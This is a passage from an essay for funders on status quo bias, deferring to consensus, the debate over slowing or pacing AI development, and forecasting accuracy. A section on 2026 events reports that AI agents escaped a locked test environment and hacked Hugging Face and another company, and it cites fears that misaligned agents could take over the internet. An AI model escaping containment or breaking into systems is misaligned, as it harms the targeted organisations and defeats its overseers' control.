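Karnofsky thought that most people regress to normality far too much, but that effective altruists often do it too little. The same advice could therefore improve one funder's decisions and make another's worse. A government department that has never funded anything unusual may need to hear that consensus is often wrong, while a funder whose friends all work on AI safety may need to hear that consensus deserves more weight. That funder should also ask whose idea of normal they are regressing towards.

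The best-known attack on deference from this circle is the 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argued that people should look at a field's incentives before trusting its consensus. Share prices are hard to beat because anyone who finds a mistake can make money by trading on it, which also corrects the price. By contrast, Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight, at enormous cost to the country, and he found this credible because its officials had little to gain personally from fixing the problem. He was siding with some professional economists rather than relying only on his own theory. He also stressed that noticing a system's failure is much easier than doing better oneself.

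A defender of institutions can accept that they make mistakes all the time and still doubt that a particular critic can find those mistakes without making worse ones. Scientific fields, courts and companies all have ways of correcting errors, and a critic who remembers only the famous failures will underrate them. Many conventions, such as audits and hiring experienced managers, also reflect the efforts of a great many people who wanted to run organizations well. Showing that even one consensus is wrong takes a lot of work, so a person who rejects ten probably hasn't done the work for all ten.

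Yudkowsky's method also has a weakness, because you can easily invent a story about bad incentives for any group that disagrees with you. But both sides would trust a consensus more if the people behind it had tried hard, stood to gain from being right and learned from their results. By that standard, an AI funder should usually follow convention on how to audit a grantee, but has much less reason to follow it when judging whether publishing an alignment method will bring dangerous systems closer.

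### Many reasons or one excuse

Toner's worry that cluster thinking resembles rationalization is especially relevant to conventional choices, because reasons for them are easy to find. She was responding to Karnofsky's suspicion, in a post for GiveWell, that an intelligent person who gives a single weak reason for a belief may be drawing on many others that they can't put into words. That may be true, but someone with no good reasons would also give a single weak one.

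Karnofsky said he usually needs a lot of thought and information to tell the difference, and until then he gives the person's view intermediate weight. He wanted sequence thinkers to be slower to dismiss people, especially those who are credible for other reasons. This is sensible advice for judging others, but Beckstead was at least as worried about fooling himself, because critics rarely bother to refute several of his arguments at once.

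Suppose a funder has ten independent reasons to think that a conventional grant is better than an unusual one, and each multiplies the odds by 1.3. Starting from even odds, the funder should be 93% confident. If a critic refutes one reason, confidence should fall only to 91%, so a funder who hardly reacts may be reasoning well. If the critic refutes five, it should fall to 79%. A funder who is still 93% confident either is rationalizing or has found new reasons suspiciously quickly.

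The funder can check this by writing down the reasons, and how much each one counts, before asking for criticism. Without that record, the funder can't tell afterwards whether the fifth lost argument should have changed the decision.

### A convention with an unknown sign

Even solid evidence for a convention may concern the wrong outcome. The departmental mailing list that Bostrom imagined is a very conventional choice. Many organizations have one, people like them, and a secretary who refused to set one up for fear of hastening AI would look ridiculous. But that experience shows only that mailing lists save time, not whether a more efficient computer science department makes the arrival of powerful AI better or worse.

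To use invented numbers, suppose the time saved is worth 1 unit. The list also brings AI forward very slightly, which does either 10 units of harm or 10 units of good. If *q* is the probability of harm, the list is worth

1 − 10*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 11 − 20*q*

This is negative if *q* is above 55%. Hearing from a thousand more departments that love their mailing lists wouldn't change *q* at all.

The obvious objection is that a secretary who took this seriously would have to obstruct everything useful in the department, including the work of anyone there trying to make AI safer. The argument about AI is also so uncertain that, under Karnofsky's weight limit, ordinary convenience would decide the matter. That seems right for a mailing list. But when a foundation considers paying to make AI research in general more productive, the main effect of the grant is its effect on AI. A long record of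 happy researchers is then very weak evidence about whether that effect is good or bad.

### What is the status quo in AI?

A conservative policy on AI could preserve today's capabilities, today's rate of progress or today's rules, but it can't preserve all three.

| Policy | Capabilities | Rate of progress | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass no new laws | Change | May change | Stay the same |
| Cap progress at last year's rate | Change | Stays the same | Change |
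| Stop building more capable systems | Stay the same | Falls to zero | Change |

Someone who opposes new laws and someone who wants to halt development can both claim to be defending the status quo. A policymaker may treat whichever description they hear first as the default.

People also tend to stay close to a default when choosing a quantity. In another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, students divided water between a town and its farmers during a drought. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when an earlier official had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when the official had given it 300,000. People choosing a pace for AI may likewise stay close to the pace they are used to.

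### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect status quo bias. They imagined a safe and affordable technology for raising human intelligence. Anyone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad should say whether lowering it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they need to explain why the present level happens to be about right.

The LessWrong page *reversal test* quotes the rationale that when a quantity could take a wide range of values and very few are better than their neighbours, it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of those few.

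Here is how the test might go with a policymaker who opposes slowing AI down:

1. Choose the quantity. Here it is the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve, with everything else held constant.
2. Ask whether half the present rate would be better. The policymaker says no.
3. Ask whether twice the present rate would be better. If the answer is yes, the policymaker thinks that faster is better and isn't defending the status quo.
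4. If the answer is no again, ask why the present rate is about right.

The last question is hard to answer. The present rate of AI development depends on investment, chip supply and competition between companies, and nobody chose it to balance the benefits of AI against its dangers. If the best rate were equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twice the present one, there would be only a 10% chance that the best rate was within a tenth of the present one.

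But the other 90% would be split evenly between slower and faster, so the test gives no reason to prefer either, and choosing between them takes a separate argument. Bostrom, for example, favoured slower progress in computer hardware in 2014, because faster computers would make AI arrive sooner and let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. He also noted that someone who expected another technology to cause human extinction soon might want AI as early as possible.

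The policymaker might reply that any change of pace is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, addresses this reply. Suppose that a breakthrough in chips is about to double the pace of AI, and the government introduces limits that cancel out the increase. Years later the advantage from the new chips runs out, so if the limits stay in place, the pace will fall to half of today's. If the policymaker would leave the limits alone, the original objection was probably to making a change, not to slower progress. If they would repeal the limits to keep today's pace, they seem to value that pace, but they still need to explain why.

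The test also applies to people who want to stop at today's capabilities but wouldn't want to go back to weaker systems. They too have to explain why the present level is about right. One answer is that people have experience with today's systems and none with more powerful ones, so the risk rises sharply just above the present level. This is a substantive reason, but it would also have justified stopping at every earlier level.

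Bostrom and Ord acknowledged that people can often give the reason the test requires. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argued that Bostrom and Ord had overlooked one way of doing so, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they believed. Its biggest limitation in AI is that nobody can change the pace of progress while holding everything else constant. A law in one country, an international agreement and a shortage of chips could each slow progress by the same amount but leave very different companies in the lead. The test also works badly for rules, because many rules have no obvious opposite.

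The test reveals only a possible bias, which doesn't make the conclusion false. A policymaker could oppose every change of pace out of pure habit and still be right that a particular law would put a less careful developer in the lead.

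## Two tests from AI: slowing development and forecasting progress

In 2022 very few people who worried about AI were trying to slow it down, but in September 2026 the leaders of the four biggest AI developers all backed a slower pace. This shift can be partly explained both by changes in the facts and by the earlier failure to consider the idea fairly.

### Reasons for dismissing a slowdown

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that slowing down AI deserved a hearing. She described people around her who had spent some fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI to protect humanity. When that proved too hard, they still dismissed asking others not to build dangerous AI, because it would take too much coordination. Grace had no strong view on whether to slow any particular research. But she thought the first guess about whether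 to slow down should be "probably", and that people should hold plans to slow AI to the same standard of ambition as plans to design a protective one.

Many of the reasons she had heard against a slowdown concerned consequences. If safety advocates slowed the United States or the most careful companies, less careful developers would build advanced AI first. Worldwide coordination looked hopeless, and regulators didn't understand AI. Fast progress now might make later progress smoother, and safety research might be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive. Advanced AI might also reduce other risks to humanity. Any of these could make a slowdown useless or harmful, so they deserved some weight.

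Other reasons were about how a slowdown would feel or look, which isn't evidence about whether it would help. Obstructing someone else's project is uncomfortable. People who appreciated technology didn't want to side with Luddites, and some pictured sabotage or terrorism instead of duller methods like shared rules for when to delay a release. Grace also sensed an assumption that slowing a technology would be unheard of, and agreed with another writer that the subject had been close to taboo.

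The fear of offending AI researchers is harder to classify. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who expected a push for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". If the advocates lost their influence over how companies build AI as a result, that would be a real harm. Grace replied that people were calling such a push a betrayal when they meant that AI researchers might punish them for it. Plenty of people outside the AI safety community could campaign for a slowdown anyway.

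She also argued that restraint is fairly normal. Concerns about safety or ethics have held back human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year. That example suggests that a society can slow a valuable technology for decades, and that doing so can be a terrible mistake.

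### When racing makes sense

Grace found that whether the arms-race objection holds depends on the numbers. In one of her examples, two sides each decide whether to give up 1 unit to build powerful AI. If only one builds it, that side takes 10 units from the other. But if either side builds it, there is a probability *d* of a disaster in which both sides lose 10 units instead.

A lone builder can then expect 9 − 20*d*, compared with 0 if nobody builds. If the other side is building, joining in yields −1 − 10*d* and holding back yields −10. Grace worked this out for a *d* of 50%. Other values give:

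| Chance of disaster | Best choice if the other side builds | Best choice if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Build | Hold back |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Only the top row is an ordinary arms race. As Grace pointed out, human extinction would also be far worse than losing ten times the cost of the research. If a disaster means a loss of 100 units, building first makes sense only when *d* is below about 8%. But a side that is certain the other will build should still build when *d* is as high as 90%, because in this model one builder creates as much danger as two. So the case for restraint depends heavily on whether the other side will hold back too.

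In another of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the other side is racing as fast as it can. The best choice is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, because half the benefit of one side's safety work carries over to the other, and making the opponent safer is worth more than winning recklessly. Grace considered these models rough, and claimed only that going faster isn't obviously right.

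If Grace described her circle accurately, its members regressed to their own idea of normality, in which designing a superintelligence was ordinary work and campaigning against one was odd. Hardly anyone examined the option of slowing down. Their mistake wasn't weighing too many perspectives, since they could also have consulted the history of other technologies or talked to strangers, with whom Grace had no trouble discussing the danger. Grace warned, though, that she could see only one corner of a large community, and that some people were working on similar plans under other names.

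### How a pause could backfire

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The AI researcher Nora Belrose responded with *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Belrose thought some earlier alignment research may have done more harm than good by spreading misleading ideas, and expected a pause to make this problem worse. In Belrose's view, progress would stall, and plausible but false speculation would become orthodoxy because researchers would have no new evidence to refute it. Even if they all agreed, their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

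*Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, repeats the worry that only the most careful developers would obey a pause, and adds the danger that AI development could catch up suddenly afterward. If the computing power available for training triples every year, a company could jump to nine times as much after a two-year pause, instead of taking two smaller steps and fixing problems after each.

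Matthew Barnett worried that an AI pause might never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* contrasts moratoriums that scientists or governments soon lifted, such as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA, with others that became indefinite bans. He thought an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good.

These arguments all depend on how the pause works. Researchers could keep experimenting on existing models, so their work would stall only once they had learned most of what they could from those models. The jump after the pause would be smaller if the pause also limited chip production. Careful companies would fall behind only if others carried on. One LessWrong reader of Belrose thought the main question was whether other countries would join. The same reader rejected the idea that supporters of a pause have a special burden of proof, arguing that most technologies have almost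 no chance of causing a catastrophe, so anyone who thinks AI has a significant chance of causing one already considers it an exception.

To use invented numbers, suppose a pause is worth +10 if every leading developer stops and −6 if only the careful ones do. If *j* is the chance that they all stop, its expected value is

10*j* − 6(1 − *j*) = 16*j* − 6

This is positive if *j* is above 37.5%. Two people could agree on what would happen in each case and still disagree about the sign because one is more hopeful about China.

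In *We're Not Ready* (October 2023), Karnofsky wrote that the whole world would pause AI development if it were up to him, but he was less sure about a partial pause. He supported responsible scaling policies, under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and commits to stopping if its protections aren't good enough. He considered these policies a robustly good compromise with people who disagreed with him.

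Cluster thinking tends to produce this kind of compromise, since it favours options that look acceptable from many points of view. Experts already supported the general idea. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that leading labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But respondents could agree while setting different thresholds for "sufficiently dangerous", and a company's own policy doesn't bind its competitors. Karnofsky is also married to the president of Anthropic, which had just adopted such a policy, so a funder shouldn't treat his support and the company's as two independent opinions.

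### From "pause" to "pacing"

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had escaped from a locked test environment and had also hacked into at least one other company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

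A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In the invented example above, a pause is worth −2 if there is a 25% chance that everyone stops. Better ways to check on other developers might raise that chance to 50%, making a pause worth +2. So a person who opposes a pause today can consistently want to prepare for one, though Karnofsky's warning that a power to restrict AI is never neutral still applies.

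Mowshowitz admired the letter for separating preparing from acting, and for using the term "pacing" instead of the older "pause" and "slowdown". People could sign without agreeing about when to act or how bad the danger is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement with how much the bridge could improve commutes.

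Both have a point. The careful wording attracted signatures but made each one less informative, since someone who strongly opposed slowing down in 2026 could have signed. By one rough count based on LinkedIn figures, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The rest may have disagreed, been too busy, or never seen the text.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

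Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that he feared agents as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could, within 6 to 12 months, be capable enough to take over the whole internet.

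Amodei still thinks that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. That is also the best answer, at least for a slowdown now, to Belrose's argument that a pause would stall research.

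If Amodei is right about both years, the net effect of slowing AI changed from negative to positive between 2023 and 2026. The people who dismissed the idea in 2022 would have been right at the time, even if some of them were mostly avoiding embarrassment. But Grace also wanted people to think about slowing AI and prepare for it. In their letter, the employees complain that the world still lacks the tools to slow AI down deliberately, and people could have started building those tools in 2022, however weak the models were.

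In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and give society some control over the pace of the most advanced work.

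The limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If a company finished a new model every three months, a 90-day wait would almost entirely prevent its newest model from helping to build the next one, while a 14-day wait would take up only about 15% of the time between models.

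Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times reports that this helped the company put more people on security and find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That partly answers Amodei's old question about what to do with the time, though securing a company's systems is much easier than solving alignment.

### Objections to the plan

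David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the required checks and small ones can't. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add the reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them. The objection seems strongest against fixed costs like audits. It is weaker against the waiting period, at least in Anthropic's version. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes that version as applying to models that advance the frontier, so it would burden whoever is in the lead.

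In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the leading company to decide how fast development goes. His objection is about who should be in charge, so it could support a stricter slowdown under public control. Mowshowitz's criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) could also support stricter limits, since he considers even Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate.

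China is the hardest problem for the plan. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's admission that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, who would otherwise pull ahead. If that lead is six months, the plan can gain about six months. Getting the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for might therefore require an agreement with China, which people in 2022 thought was hopeless.

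When Amodei published his September essay, Elon Musk endorsed it within an hour, Altman within two and a half, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis by the evening. The four men's judgments were not independent, because three were responding to the fourth and all faced politicians threatening stricter rules. Their agreement still provided some information. Each leader had seen his own company's unreleased models, and Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year, partly because it had too much safety work to do.

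Slowing AI development has recently become popular, which is good evidence that people had neglected the idea, since so many found merit in it once they looked. Its popularity doesn't show that the idea was right, then or now. A funder who trusted the consensus in AI safety circles would have concluded in 2022 that slowing AI was hopeless, and would probably conclude in late 2026 that it is necessary, without examining whether China will cooperate.

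### The forecasting tournament

Forecasts of AI progress make a clearer test, because forecasters write down numbers that can later be compared with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Tetlock, whose "foxes" Karnofsky had cited when he first described cluster thinking, was one of the organizers. The participants included 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other.

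Months of discussion barely reduced the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts about AI. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median expert put it at 3%.

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute scored the forecasts that had come due by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

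| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If the four results were unrelated, the superforecasters would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500. That would favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. But the results are closely related, because general improvements in language models raise all of these scores. If we counted them as a single surprise and used only the Olympiad result, the evidence would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The real figure is presumably in between, so this is good but not overwhelming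 evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

Regression to normality doesn't seem to fully explain why superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Skilled forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and distrust dramatic claims, which works badly when something dramatic is happening. But the experts, who had less reason to find rapid AI progress strange, underestimated it too. Both groups also overestimated progress in some climate technologies, including cheap green hydrogen, so they weren't simply betting against change. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

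The scores do show that the two groups' errors were correlated. Both erred in the same direction, so no average of their forecasts could have beaten the experts alone. An equal average would have given the Olympiad result a probability of about 5.5%. A funder who had asked only superforecasters would have benefited from also asking the experts, but adding more people from either group would have helped little, because there were few independent perspectives among them.

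### Almost everyone was too slow

More recent forecasts followed the same pattern. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most people, but he too had predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

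This is a problem for cluster thinking. There is good reason to discount what company leaders say about AI, since they profit when investors are excited, but doing so in this period would have made the forecast worse. An average across all four groups would probably also have been too low, because three of the four were.

Unlike the others, the leaders also had access to models that the public hadn't seen. A funder who asked only whether they were biased would have missed this. But a single period of fast progress can't show whether accurate forecasts came from knowledge or habit, since anyone who always predicts fast progress will score well when progress is fast. Applying the leaders' kind of optimism to green hydrogen would have been a costly mistake for a funder.

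Distrusting dramatic forecasts may therefore work fairly well across technologies and still fail in AI. This resembles Wiblin's conjecture that cluster thinking makes people right more often but fails them where the stakes are highest. But AI is only one example, and people studied it closely because it had surprised them.

### From a slow forecast to a sign error

A person can be badly wrong about how fast AI will progress and still judge correctly whether each intervention helps or harms. Suppose a funder pays to protect AI companies from hackers, and expects dangerous systems in thirty years when they are three years away. The funder will underestimate the urgency and probably spend too little, too late, but the work is good in either case.

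Whether an intervention helps or does harm can depend on how fast AI is progressing. Suppose that slowing AI always does 3 units of harm, through delayed benefits and a smaller lead, but does 10 units of good if dangerous systems are close. If *p* is the probability that they are close, the expected value of slowing down is 10*p* − 3, which is positive when *p* is above 30%. A funder who puts *p* at 10% expects a loss of 2 units and opposes the slowdown, while one who puts *p* at 50% expects a gain of 2. If the second funder is right, the first has made a sign error entirely because of a bad forecast.

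It can also lead someone to support a harmful project. A funder who expects to have decades may pay for research that makes models more capable, because more capable models are better to study and a slight acceleration seems harmless. If only three years remain, the same acceleration might use up time that safety researchers badly need.

The tournament results don't show how many people made such errors. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run. The superforecasters' inaccurate benchmark forecasts don't refute their 0.38% estimate, because someone could have expected AI to win gold at the Olympiad and still thought extinction very unlikely.

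A funder can often avoid settling the dispute by working out the threshold at which an intervention's sign would change. In the earlier example, restricting AI to a single project does more good than harm only if the risk of a takeover is above 10%. If we treat the extinction forecasts as a rough guide to that risk, both the superforecasters and the AI experts would reject the policy, even though their forecasts differ by a factor of eight. For the slowdown with a threshold of 30%, however, the funder needs to know whether to believe the people who expect dangerous systems soon.
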